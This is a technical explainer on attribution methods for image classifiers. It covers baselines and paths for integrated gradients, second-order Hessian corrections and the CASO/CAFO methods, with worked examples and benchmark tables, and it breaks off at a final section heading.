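Integrated gradients gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero there. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no credit, as with gradient times input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this on a real classifier, where the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. Any other single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour.

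Changing the product classifier's baseline to (1, 0), which already contains the head, gives the wing a credit of 1 and the head a credit of 0, although the classifier needs both. The total credit stays the same because the output is 0 at either baseline.

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels no credit. That would be right if black meant missing information, but in a photograph it doesn't. Sturmfels and colleagues compare this to a medical model that uses a patient's blood sugar. Zero is a convenient baseline, but a patient whose blood sugar really was zero would be dying, and integrated gradients would give that reading no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

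Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero for the class and contains no signal. Both a black image and random noise meet these conditions, and they preferred black because it may give cleaner edges. They added the second condition because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of, say, a microscope so that its score for "elephant" falls to zero. If that picture were the baseline, the credits for a real elephant could include artefacts of it.

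### Blurred, noisy and averaged baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to the black baseline. One alternative sets each pixel to the extreme value farthest from its value in the image, so that every pixel differs from the baseline. This baseline is a crude negative of the image and contains a lot of information about it, so it can hardly represent absence.

People readily understand a blurred baseline as an image with information missing. It also gives more credit to fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. The inside of a large, evenly coloured object would get little credit even if its colour decided the classification.

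A random-noise baseline favours no particular colour or texture, but some pixels will match it by chance and lose their credit. Averaging the maps from many such baselines reduces this effect. When the noise is Gaussian and centred on the image, the averaged map is closely related to SmoothGrad. The main differences are that it multiplies each slope by the noise instead of the noisy pixel value, and samples points all along the line from baseline to image rather than only at the noisy end.

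Expected gradients, a method that Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and co-workers, uses training images as baselines. Each step draws a training image x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, computes (x_i − x′_i) times the slope at the blended image, and adds the result to a running average. The credits then sum to the output for the image minus the average output for the training images. The sum needs more samples to converge than it does with a single baseline, because the average runs over images as well as over α.

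Averaging only partly solves the colour problem. For a linear score with weights w_i, expected gradients gives each pixel w_i times the difference between its value and its average over the training images, so a pixel at its average value still gets no credit. Similarly, averaging the maps for a black and a white baseline gives the same result as using a mid-grey baseline when the score is linear. For a nonlinear score, averaging over baselines isn't equivalent to using a single average baseline, so how much it helps depends on the network.

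Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by replacing the most highly credited pixels in 1,000 images and recording how far the class's logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, so the ranking depends partly on whether the test and the method represent missing pixels in the same way. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

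### Credit that cancels in the total but not in the map

Integrated gradients maps are speckled too, partly because of the path. For many images, the output rises steeply while the picture is still dark, then levels off. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the output hardly changed after α = 0.3, yet the gradients remained large for the rest of the path.

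This is possible because the output's change at each step is a sum over all pixels, in which large contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Over the flat stretch, one background pixel might collect +0.2 and another −0.2. Their sum is zero, so the completeness check still passes, but both pixels appear in the map. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that gradients at different points on the path tend to point in similar directions, so these contributions accumulate instead of averaging out.

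It is debatable whether they are noise. The network does respond to those pixels in the dimmed images, and the map shows this correctly. But dimmed photographs may be unlike anything in the training data, and Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain gradients on such inputs. A user who wants to know about the photograph has little reason to care how the network responds to a nearly black version of it.

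### Guided IG and IG²

Kapishnikov and colleagues responded by changing the path. In Guided IG, each step takes the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes towards the image. Pixels with steep slopes therefore change last, which is meant to keep the path away from places where irrelevant gradients are large.

The method keeps completeness, implementation invariance and sensitivity, but loses linearity because the path now depends on the function. It can also be unstable. In the product classifier, the two slopes are equal on the straight line, so moving both regions together would give (0.5, 0.5). But if the head gets slightly ahead, its slope becomes the smaller one, so the method keeps moving the head until it is complete. The wing then moves alone and gets nearly all the credit. If the wing gets ahead first, the head gets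 nearly all the credit instead.

Guided IG also has practical drawbacks. Each step depends on the gradients at the previous one, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel. The user must also choose the fraction of pixels to move and the number of "anchors", the points where the path must rejoin the straight line.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, use the network to determine the baseline too. They pick a reference image from another class, then use gradient descent to change the original image step by step so that the network's internal representation of it, usually taken from the second-to-last layer, moves closer to that of the reference. The sequence of altered images is the path, and the last one is the baseline. This avoids the arbitrary black image and much of the flat stretch, but the user has to choose a reference image, a layer, a step size and a number of steps.

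### Self-guided integrated gradients

Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, try to do without a baseline or a reference image. Their method, SIGMA, starts at the image and lowers the confidence in the predicted class as follows:

1. Draw +1 or −1 at random for every pixel, and scale this pattern down to make a small perturbation.
2. Measure the confidence with the perturbation added and with it subtracted. The difference gives a rough estimate of which way is downhill.
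3. Move the image a short distance in that direction.
4. Compute the ordinary gradient map of the confidence at the new image.
5. Rescale that map so that its values sum to the drop in confidence since the last step, and add it to the total.
6. Stop when the confidence falls below 1 per cent.

They repeat the whole procedure seven times and average the results, because the random patterns produce a different path each time.

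The credits always add up to the total drop in confidence, but only because step 5 rescales them. Random numbers rescaled in the same way would also satisfy completeness, so it is no longer a useful check. Step 5 doesn't multiply the slopes by the pixels' changes, so for a linear score, every step gives credit in proportion to the slopes, however much each pixel moved. SIGMA therefore measures something closer to local sensitivity, averaged along a path, than to contribution. Step 5 also divides by the sum of the slopes, which can be tiny or negative when positive and negative slopes nearly cancel.

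SIGMA fails on the saturating classifier. With perturbations of 0.5, the largest size that Henry and colleagues recommend, the sum x1 + x2 never drops below 1, so the output is 1 on both sides, the estimated slope is zero, and the image never changes. Softmax confidence is never perfectly flat, so a real network shouldn't stop the method completely, but confidence is nearly flat when a prediction is very confident.

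Henry and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 images per dataset by revealing pixels in order of credit and measuring how quickly the model's confidence recovered. They did not obtain meaningful IG² maps for the transformer. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Images and network | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | IG² | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
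| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.75 |
| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Baggage X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

SIGMA beats plain integrated gradients by 0.01 to 0.07 on the five other tests and trails it by 0.01 on the transformer. Comparisons with human annotations are more mixed. In the baggage X-rays, the most highly credited pixel fell inside the expert-marked region 58 per cent of the time with SIGMA and 23 per cent with integrated gradients. In the lung scans, the figures were 58 per cent for SIGMA and 94 per cent for integrated gradients.

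The end of the path is also a problem. In one example, a goldfish image turned into images that people would still recognise as a goldfish but the network classified as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead. Henry and colleagues say that such images mimic an adversarial attack, and they use them to make a classifier more robust. These images are very close to the kind of baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. So the path may show which pixels can fool the network rather than which identify a goldfish.

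### Aiming for an undecided network

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the endpoint by the network's prediction for it instead of its appearance. They look for an altered image to which the network gives every class equal probability, and approach it through a series of intermediate predictions. This is an appealing definition of "no evidence" because it doesn't depend on whether the object is black. Many images could produce an undecided prediction, so they penalize rough textures and limit the step size, and these settings influence which image the path reaches.

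The path may also end before reaching the intended equal probabilities. Completeness then holds only relative to the image where the path ended, apart from a small numerical error. A tighter limit on step size usually reduced that error but left the final prediction further from equal probabilities.

FRInGe had the best average on five of six ImageNet networks in a test of whether the size of the credits matches the rise in confidence as pixels are restored. Blur IG, an older method whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image, did better than FRInGe when only the order of the pixels counted. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this may be partly because the test blurs pixels.

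### Is it the path or the baseline?

Papers that propose new paths often compare them with a straight line from black. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also varies the baseline, which is unusual. Its path adds the strongest large-scale patterns in the image first and fine detail last. The method takes about 16 per cent longer than using the straight line and has one extra setting, which controls how much the stages overlap. The path keeps linearity because it doesn't depend on the network. But pixel values can rise and fall as patterns are added, so a pixel that ends at its baseline value can still get credit, and non-decreasing positivity can fail.

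The test used 500 ImageNet images and one network, ResNet18. The score is the network's average confidence as pixels are restored in order of credit, minus its average confidence as they are removed in the same order.

| Path | Black baseline | Average-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

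With a black baseline, the spectral path scores more than twice as high as the straight line. With a blurred one, the difference is only 0.010, and Guided IG scores slightly worse than the straight line. Changing the baseline alone nearly doubles the straight line's score. The straight line scores best with a blurred baseline, Guided IG with average colour, and the spectral path with black.

Much of the apparent benefit of a new path may therefore come from avoiding the worst effects of a black baseline, at least on this network and this score. Henry and colleagues compared SIGMA with integrated gradients and Guided IG from a black baseline only, so we can't tell from their results whether SIGMA would beat a straight-line path from a blurred image.

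## What does a Hessian correction change?

Integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds of gradients because the gradient changes between the baseline and the image. The Hessian at the image describes how the gradient changes near the image, so one can use it to estimate the average gradient along the path without computing gradients at other points. Singla and colleagues instead use the Hessian to refine their estimate of how much a change to the image would raise the loss.

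### The curvature inside integrated gradients

Let s = x − x′ be the difference between the image and the baseline, and let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of f at the image. The blended image x′ + αs differs from the real one by −(1 − α)s, so its gradient is approximately

∇f(x′ + αs) ≈ g − (1 − α)Hs

As α goes from 0 to 1, the factor 1 − α averages ½. Multiplying the average slope by each pixel's change therefore gives

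IG_i = s_i × (g_i − ½(Hs)_i + higher terms)

The Hessian correction subtracts ½ s_i (Hs)_i from s_i g_i, which is gradient times input measured from the chosen baseline. The corrected map is the series for integrated gradients, truncated after the Hessian term. The omitted terms depend on third and higher derivatives, which describe how the curvature changes. These derivatives are zero for a quadratic function, so its corrected map equals integrated gradients exactly.

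Ramsauer (2026), in *What Input×Gradient Misses*, derives an exact formula for smooth functions by integrating by parts:

IG_i = s_i × (g_i − ∫₀¹ α (H_α s)_i dα)

Here H_α is the Hessian at the blended image. The factor α gives curvature near the image more weight than curvature near the baseline. If the Hessian is constant along the path, the integral is ½Hs again. Ramsauer's example is f = x² with a baseline of zero. Gradient times input gives 2x², twice the output, and the curvature term removes the excess x².

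The correction can change the ranking of the pixels as well as the total of their scores. For f = x1² + 1.5 × x2, with both pixels at 1 and a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 1.5. The correction lowers x1's score to 1 and leaves x2's unchanged, so x2 now ranks first.

In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) worked out how integrated gradients divides the credit for each term of the Taylor expansion among the pixels. A pixel gets all the credit for its own curvature, and two pixels share the credit for their interaction equally. Credit for higher-order terms is divided in proportion to the exponents, so for x1² × x2 with a zero baseline, x1 gets two thirds and x2 one third. Deng and colleagues count this as correct because only the pixels involved in an interaction get credit for it. But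 any split between those pixels would meet that requirement, so it doesn't justify the equal shares.

For the product classifier, f = x1 × x2, the Hessian H has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. With s = (1, 1), Hs is (1, 1), and the correction changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). The result matches integrated gradients exactly because f is quadratic.

For the saturating classifier, the corrected map is still (0, 0) because the gradient and the Hessian at the image are both zero, while integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). All the curvature is at the kink halfway along the path, where each slope drops from 1 to 0. Integration by parts still works if one treats the kink as a jump in slope, which enters the integral as its size times its position α. Subtracting ½ × (−1) from the zero slope at the image gives the missing 0.5. In a ReLU network, any difference between a logit's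 integrated gradients and its gradient times input comes from such kinks, which the Hessian at the image does not capture.

### When one correction is not enough

The correction can also fail on smooth functions. Suppose a classifier recognizes a bird only when its head, wing and tail are all present, so that f = x1 × x2 × x3. From a blank baseline, integrated gradients gives each region a third of the credit. Gradient times input gives each region 1, and the Hessian correction then subtracts 1, leaving each with 0. With a fourth necessary region, each would end up with −0.5. The derivatives are correct, but the baseline is too far from the image for a quadratic to approximate f well between them.

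Deng and colleagues measured the gap between the second-order formula and integrated gradients on 3,000 small images of handwritten digits, using networks with smooth sigmoid activations instead of ReLUs. They divided the squared difference between the two maps by the squared size of the integrated-gradients map. The gap was 0.12 per cent for a quadratic model, where the only error comes from numerical integration, and 3.5 per cent for a three-layer fully connected network. It was 40 per cent for a three-layer convolutional network, which is more typical of image classifiers. The gap tended to be larger on images where the quadratic approximation predicted the network's output poorly, with a correlation of 0.72.

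A correction may improve on the gradient even if it fails to reproduce integrated gradients. In the same study, Deng and colleagues removed squares from the digits and checked how well each map predicted the change in output. On the convolutional network, the average error score fell from 0.48 with the first-order map to 0.27 with the second-order map. With softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.75.

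Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found similar overshooting in language models when they used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. In the worst of their 14 combinations of model and task, one Hessian correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, but five smaller steps, each with its own correction, lowered it to 18 per cent.

### Credit for pairs of regions

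Integrated gradients gives both toy classifiers (0.5, 0.5) because it includes interactions between pixels in the credit for each pixel. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) keeps the interactions separate by applying integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each pixel's credit as a function of the image, and the second divides that credit among all the pixels. The result is a table with an entry for every pair of pixels, where each row sums to one pixel's ordinary credit. For smooth functions, this is the same as an earlier method, Integrated Hessians.

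Working this through by hand separates the two toy classifiers:

| Entry | Product classifier | Saturating classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Head with itself | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Head with wing | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Wing with head | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Wing with itself | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The head–wing entries are positive when the classifier needs both regions and negative when either is enough. The entries for single regions are harder to interpret. For example, the head's entry with itself is 0.25 in the product classifier, although the head alone has no effect on the output.

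Butler and colleagues tested the method on a formula that multiplies some of its eight inputs together. They fitted a model to 500 noisy samples, and the attributions recovered which inputs interacted. A full table for a colour photograph would be as large as the Hessian, so the approach is more practical for a few dozen regions than for pixels.

### The image change that most raises the loss

Singla and colleagues need no baseline, because they credit each pixel with the size of its change in Δ, the penalised image change that most raises the loss. Their first-order method is CAFO, short for context-aware first-order, and it maximises

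gᵀΔ − λ1 Σ|Δ_i| − λ2 ΣΔ_i²

CASO, the second-order version, adds the curvature term:

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ1 Σ|Δ_i| − λ2 ΣΔ_i²

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss. The size penalty λ2 discourages large changes, and the sparsity penalty λ1 discourages changing many pixels. Mehrotra still included both methods among the comparisons for H-Sets in 2026.

Curvature has the opposite sign in CASO from its sign in integrated gradients. Integrated gradients measures the change from the baseline to the image, so it subtracts the slope that built up along the way. CASO measures the effect of changing the image, and upward curvature makes that change raise the loss more than the gradient alone predicts. Singla and colleagues proved that the loss never curves downwards in any direction within a linear piece of a ReLU network, so the Hessian term can raise the predicted loss but can't lower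 it.

Neither CAFO nor CASO multiplies its result by the pixel values. Singla and colleagues object to this multiplication partly because it makes the map depend on how the image is encoded. If someone adds a constant to every pixel value and adjusts the first layer to compensate, the classifier's decisions and gradients stay the same, but gradient times input changes. Both methods avoid this problem, but they measure sensitivity rather than contribution, so a pixel whose effect on every logit has saturated gets no credit.

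### The size penalty

With λ1 = 0, both problems have simple solutions. The derivative of the CASO objective with respect to Δ is g + HΔ − 2λ2Δ, and setting it to zero gives

Δ_CASO = (2λ2 I − H)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dropping H gives the loss gradient again, apart from its scale:

Δ_CAFO = g / (2λ2)

(The main text of the paper has g/λ2, but its appendix gives the correct formula, and the factor of 2 disappears when one rescales the map.)

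The eigenvectors of H are the directions that H stretches without turning. Each one's eigenvalue is the stretch factor, which equals the curvature in that direction. CASO splits the gradient into parts along these directions and divides each part by 2λ2 minus its eigenvalue, so parts with more curvature grow relative to the rest. If the whole gradient lies along one eigenvector, the correction changes only the gradient's length, and the rescaled map stays the same. The theorem about many classes predicts roughly this result for confident classifiers.

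The size penalty has to be large enough for a best change to exist. If L is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, moving a distance t along its eigenvector adds ½Lt² to the predicted loss, and the penalty subtracts λ2t² from the objective. If λ2 is below L/2, the objective rises without limit. If λ2 is above L/2, the objective bends downwards in every direction and has a single peak, though the quadratic may still be an inaccurate approximation of the real loss that far out.

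Singla and colleagues set λ2 to L/2 + 10, where L is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The added 10 affects how much the curvature can change the explanation. Suppose two pixel values have slopes of 3 and 2, and every entry of the Hessian is 2. Then L is 4, so λ2 must exceed 2, and the rule sets it to 12.

| Penalties | CAFO's changes | CASO's changes |
|---|---|---|
| λ2 = 3, λ1 = 0 | 0.500 and 0.333 | 1.333 and 1.167 |
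| λ2 = 12, λ1 = 0 | 0.125 and 0.083 | 0.146 and 0.104 |
| λ2 = 3, λ1 = 2.1 | 0.150 and 0 | 0.283 and 0.117 |

The gradient gives the first pixel 1.5 times as much credit as the second. CASO reduces this ratio to 1.14 with λ2 = 3, but only to 1.40 with λ2 = 12. In general, the rule lets CASO amplify the most curved direction by at most (L + 20)/20 relative to a flat one, so curvature can double a direction's relative weight only if L is at least 20. CASO and CAFO maps may therefore look alike because the size penalty outweighs the Hessian.

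Singla and colleagues report that once the margin exceeds some threshold, its size hardly affects the map. They may have found a stable setting, but the same result would appear if the margin were already large enough to make the effect of curvature negligible, because CASO turns into the plain gradient as λ2 grows.

### What the sparsity penalty does by itself

Without the Hessian, the sparsity penalty trims the gradient map. The exact CAFO solution is

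Δ_i = sign(g_i) × max(|g_i| − λ1, 0) / (2λ2)

Every slope smaller than λ1 becomes zero, and all the others shrink by the same amount. The surviving pixel values keep their order.

Singla and colleagues introduced this penalty so that the map would reflect the combined effects of groups of pixels, but it can't do this in CAFO. The objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel value, so each pixel's credit depends only on its own slope and the shared settings, even when two pixels belong to the same wheel.

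CASO can capture groups of pixels through the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. In the last row of the table, the loss has a slope of 2 along the second pixel, just below the threshold of 2.1, so CAFO drops that pixel. CASO keeps it because changing the first pixel raises the second pixel's slope above the threshold. So where the Hessian has little effect on the map, we also learn little about groups from the sparsity penalty.

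The penalty also needs a setting for each image, hence the "context-aware" in the names. Singla and colleagues start with λ1 at 0.00001 and multiply it by 10 until the map goes blank. Among the maps in which at least 75 per cent of the pixels are zero, they pick the one with the highest loss. The blank area is therefore poor evidence of what the classifier ignores, because even a classifier that relied on half the image would get a map that was at least three-quarters blank. Singla and colleagues nevertheless say that a well-chosen penalty lets the map reflect the sparsity that the model itself uses.

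They judged by eye that the sparse maps were less noisy than gradient maps clipped to the same proportion of zeros. This is a little surprising for CAFO, because if the clipping works on individual pixel values, both maps keep the same pixels. The visible difference would then come from subtracting λ1, which makes pixels that are only just above the cutoff look faint. The subtraction is a reasonable way to tidy a picture, but it adds no information about the classifier.

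### Using a Hessian without storing it

At four bytes per entry, the Hessian for a 224-by-224 colour image would take up about 91 gigabytes. None of the methods above needs the full table, only its product with a list of numbers v. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute this product directly. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as one moves in the direction v:

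Hv = lim (∇f(x + rv) − ∇f(x)) / r, as r goes to 0

One can approximate the product of the Hessian and a vector by computing two gradients a small distance r apart. But subtracting two nearly identical gradients loses precision when r is tiny, and a larger r makes the approximation worse. Pearlmutter instead differentiated each step of back-propagation, which gives the exact product with about as much computation as another gradient. The original paper differentiated with respect to a network's weights, but the method also works for pixels.

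A common way to compute the Hessian-vector product Hv uses two backward passes. The first computes the gradient g and records the operations used. The program then takes the dot product gᵀv. The second pass back-propagates from gᵀv to the pixels, which gives Hv because v is held fixed as the image changes.

A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, timed several such versions. With the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient on all three networks tested. With PyTorch, a more widely used library, it took roughly four to five times as long for a vision transformer and a language model. These timings are also for coefficients, so timings for pixels may differ somewhat.

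The corrected form of integrated gradients needs one Hessian-vector product, Hs. CASO takes more work because its solution contains an inverse. Singla and colleagues start from Δ = 0 and repeatedly move in the direction g + HΔ − 2λ2Δ, which takes one such product per step. When λ1 is above zero, each step also sets small changes to zero.

Singla and colleagues estimate the largest eigenvalue L with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random list of numbers by H and rescales the result. The list gradually turns towards the most curved direction, and the amount by which H stretches it approaches L. If the procedure stops early, the estimate tends to be too low, and λ2 may then fall below the true L/2. They saw this kind of failure when the margin was small, so they add 10. In their comparison of CASO with CAFO, they used ten power-method steps and ten steps to find Δ. These steps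 require about 20 products with H, which take as much computation as 40 to 60 gradients at the JAX speeds. A CASO map can therefore take as much computation as integrated gradients with a moderate number of steps.

Within a linear piece of a ReLU network, the pixels affect the loss only through the logits, which are a linear function of the pixels. With 1,000 classes, one can therefore compute all the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian from a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. Singla and colleagues did this for a 50-layer ImageNet network in about 4.2 seconds per image on a 2017 graphics card.

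A program that applies the Hessian correction to a ReLU network's logit returns the uncorrected map, without warning the user that the Hessian contributed nothing.

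## Why might the Hessian matter less when there are many classes?

CASO and CAFO both credit pixels by the image change that most raises the loss, but only CASO uses the Hessian. Singla and colleagues proved that the two maps are nearly the same when a classifier has many classes and is confident in its prediction. Most users of ImageNet classifiers may therefore be able to skip the extra computation. The theorem assumes both conditions, but its formulas suggest that they have quite different effects. Confidence shrinks the whole Hessian, whatever the number of classes. The number of classes has a less direct effect, and with only two classes the Hessian doesn't change the map at all.

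### The loss Hessian in closed form

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the loss gradient is g = W(p − y), where p and y list the values of p_i and y_i for all the classes. Differentiating g once more gives the Hessian. W and y are constant, so only p changes. The derivative of p_i with respect to z_j is p_i − p_i² when i and j are the same class and −p_i p_j when they differ. These derivatives form the matrix

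A = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule then gives

H = W A Wᵀ

All the curvature comes from the softmax, through A, and the network contributes only its logit gradients, the columns of W.

H is the covariance matrix of the logit gradients when a class is drawn at random with probabilities p. The curvature of the loss along any direction in the image is therefore the variance of the logits' slopes in that direction, which is zero if all the logits rise equally fast. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, study the same matrix as a measure of how easily a small change to the image can alter a prediction.

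The loss never curves downwards because a variance can't be negative. Adding the same pattern to every logit gradient leaves their covariance unchanged, so the softmax-shift objection doesn't apply to H. H also doesn't depend on the label, although g does.

The covariance can also be written as a sum over pairs of classes:

H = Σ_{i<j} p_i p_j (W_i − W_j)(W_i − W_j)ᵀ

In the cat-and-dog example, the logit gradients are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which differ by (0, 2). The only nonzero entry of H is the curvature along b, which is about 0.42 at a confidence of 0.88, so fur again contributes nothing.

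Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues use the closed form during training in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020). The largest eigenvalue of H limits how fast the gradient map can change near an image, so they penalise it to make the maps harder to manipulate. *SmoothHess* (2023) points out that the approach is limited to finding interactions in the loss, not the logits.

### The theorem and its proof

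The proof considers a simplified case. The network has c classes, the label is the predicted class, and the other c − 1 classes, its rivals, all have the same small probability e. The confidence is therefore p1 = 1 − (c − 1)e. The eigenvectors of A fall into three groups:

- (1, 1, …, 1) has the eigenvalue 0, because raising every logit equally changes no probability.
- (−(c − 1), 1, …, 1) has the eigenvalue c·e·p1. It raises all the rivals' logits together and lowers the predicted class's.
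- Lists that leave the predicted class alone and have rival entries summing to zero have the eigenvalue e. There are c − 2 independent lists like this.

With 1,000 classes and a confidence of 0.9, the large eigenvalue is about 0.09 and the 998 small ones are 0.0001 each. Singla and colleagues give the large eigenvalue as c·e because they ignore terms in e².

The large eigenvalue matters because of its direction. In this case p − y is (p1 − 1, e, …, e), which is e times (−(c − 1), 1, …, 1). Multiplying that eigenvector by W therefore gives a multiple of the loss gradient g. If we keep only this part of A, the Hessian becomes

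H ≈ (p1 / (1 − p1)) ggᵀ

This matrix has rank one, meaning that it turns any list of numbers into a multiple of g. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is μ = p1|g|² / (1 − p1), where |g|² is the sum of the squared slopes. Substituting it into the CASO solution gives

Δ_CASO = g / (2λ2 − μ)

The CAFO solution is g / (2λ2), so the two maps are identical after rescaling.

To justify dropping the small eigenvalues, Singla and colleagues compare the two parts of A by their Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is c·e·p1 for the large part and e√(c − 2) for the rest, so the ratio of the rest to the large part is

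√(c − 2) / (c·p1)

which goes to zero as c grows. The theorem also requires c·e to approach zero, which means that the confidence approaches one.

The proof holds only when the label is the predicted class. If the network is confidently wrong and the explanation uses the loss for the true label, g points roughly along the difference between the predicted class's logit gradient and the true class's. The direction in which H is largest still reflects the difference between the predicted class and all its rivals, so g need not align with it.

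### What the experiments varied

Singla and colleagues tested the approximation on linear models with random coefficients, since the theorem doesn't assume a trained network, and set the probabilities by hand. In one simulation, they fixed the confidence at 0.9999 and raised the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. In another, they kept 100 classes and lowered e from 0.005 to 0.000001, which raised the confidence from about 0.5 to 0.9999. The relative error between H and its rank-one approximation fell quickly in both simulations.

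The simulation with 100 classes makes confidence look more important than it is. The tested approximation omits the factor p1, so it is about twice the correct size when the confidence is 0.5. By the formulas above, the relative error for A should fall from 0.98 to 0.10 over the simulation, but with the factor restored it falls only from 0.19 to 0.10. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a more accurate correction length, which doesn't affect a rescaled map.

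Singla and colleagues also compared CASO and CAFO on 1,000 random ImageNet images, using ResNet-50, a 50-layer ReLU network. They turned off the sparsity penalty, scaled both maps to the same length and measured the difference between them. The maps were similar when the network's confidence was high and could be very different when it was low. They conjecture that CASO is more faithful when confidence is low because it accounts for curvature. They didn't test this, and the size of the difference doesn't show which map is better.

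The same trend appeared on SE-ResNet-50, a variant with smooth sigmoid functions, which the theorem doesn't cover because its logits are not piecewise linear.

Some details of these tests could make the maps look more alike than they should. The search for the CASO map takes ten steps, and the first points exactly along the gradient, so stopping too early would leave the result too close to CAFO. The main text gives the margin in the size penalty as 10, but the appendix lists a "λ2 threshold" of 20 without explaining how the two are related.

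Both networks had 1,000 classes, so the image tests show how the difference varies with confidence but not how it varies with the number of classes. Singla and colleagues list the cases of few classes and low confidence as open theoretical questions.

### Two classes leave nothing to correct

We can derive part of the answer from the closed-form Hessian and the CASO solution, without further experiments. Singla and colleagues don't report the calculations that follow.

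With two classes, the sum over pairs has a single term. The loss gradient for class 1 is −p2(W_1 − W_2), so

H = (p1 / p2) ggᵀ

exactly, at any confidence. The correction never changes the direction of the map, even when the network is undecided. A cat-or-dog classifier or a medical classifier that chooses between "disease" and "no disease" therefore gets the same map from CASO as from CAFO, provided that it is a ReLU network with a two-class softmax and there is no sparsity penalty.

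With a sparsity penalty, the maps can differ. Because H only adds a multiple of g, CASO behaves like CAFO with larger slopes, so fewer slopes fall below the threshold λ1. The CASO map is therefore a rescaled CAFO map with a smaller λ1. The Hessian still doesn't add any group of pixels that can't be found from the gradient alone.

Adding classes does not always make the effect smaller. Near full confidence, the ratio of the small part of A to the large part is √(c − 2)/c. It is 0 with two classes, rises to 0.33 with three and peaks at 0.35 with four, then falls to 0.28 with 10 classes, 0.10 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. The simulation started at 10 classes, so it covered only the range in which the ratio falls as classes are added.

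### Rivals count more than classes

Real networks don't divide the remaining probability equally. The Hessian splits in a similar way even when the rivals are unequal, as long as the label is the predicted class:

H = (p1 / (1 − p1)) ggᵀ + (1 − p1) C

C is the covariance matrix of the rivals' logit gradients, with each rival weighted by its share of the rivals' total probability. It measures how much those gradients differ from one another, so it is zero when there is only one rival. The first part only rescales the map, so any change of direction must come from C.

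Suppose a 1,000-class network has a confidence of 0.90. The table shows the ratio for A, again using Frobenius norms, for different ways of dividing the remaining 0.10 among the other classes.

| Rivals' probabilities | Ratio of the remainder to the part along p − y |
|---|---|
| One rival with 0.10 | 0 |
| One with 0.09, and 998 sharing 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Two with 0.05 each | 0.37 |
| Three with 0.033 each | 0.39 |
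| 999 with 0.0001 each | 0.04 |

The second row is the gazelle example, in which impala is the main rival. The network behaves much like a two-class classifier there, and the other 998 classes hardly matter. With two equally strong rivals, it behaves like a three-class classifier, and the ratio is about ten times as large as with 999 equal rivals. All five cases have the same number of classes and the same confidence.

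Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved bounds on all the eigenvalues of A for unequal probabilities while studying transformer attention layers, where the same matrix appears. Their bounds imply that the second-largest eigenvalue of A is at least as large as the third-largest probability. When two rivals have probability 0.05 each, the second eigenvalue is at least 0.05, however many classes with negligible probabilities are added. The largest eigenvalue in that case is 0.135, so A is far from having rank one.

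Some evidence suggests that large classifiers concentrate their probability on a small share of their classes. *Accelerated Training for Massive Classification via Dynamic Class Selection* (2018) reports that, after 23 rounds of training, a network put more than 95 per cent of the probability on its top 1,000 classes, which were 1.15 per cent of the total. The network therefore didn't split the probability equally among its roughly 87,000 classes, but we can't infer from this figure whether the top class for a typical image has one serious rival, two or several hundred.

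### Similar rivals can add up

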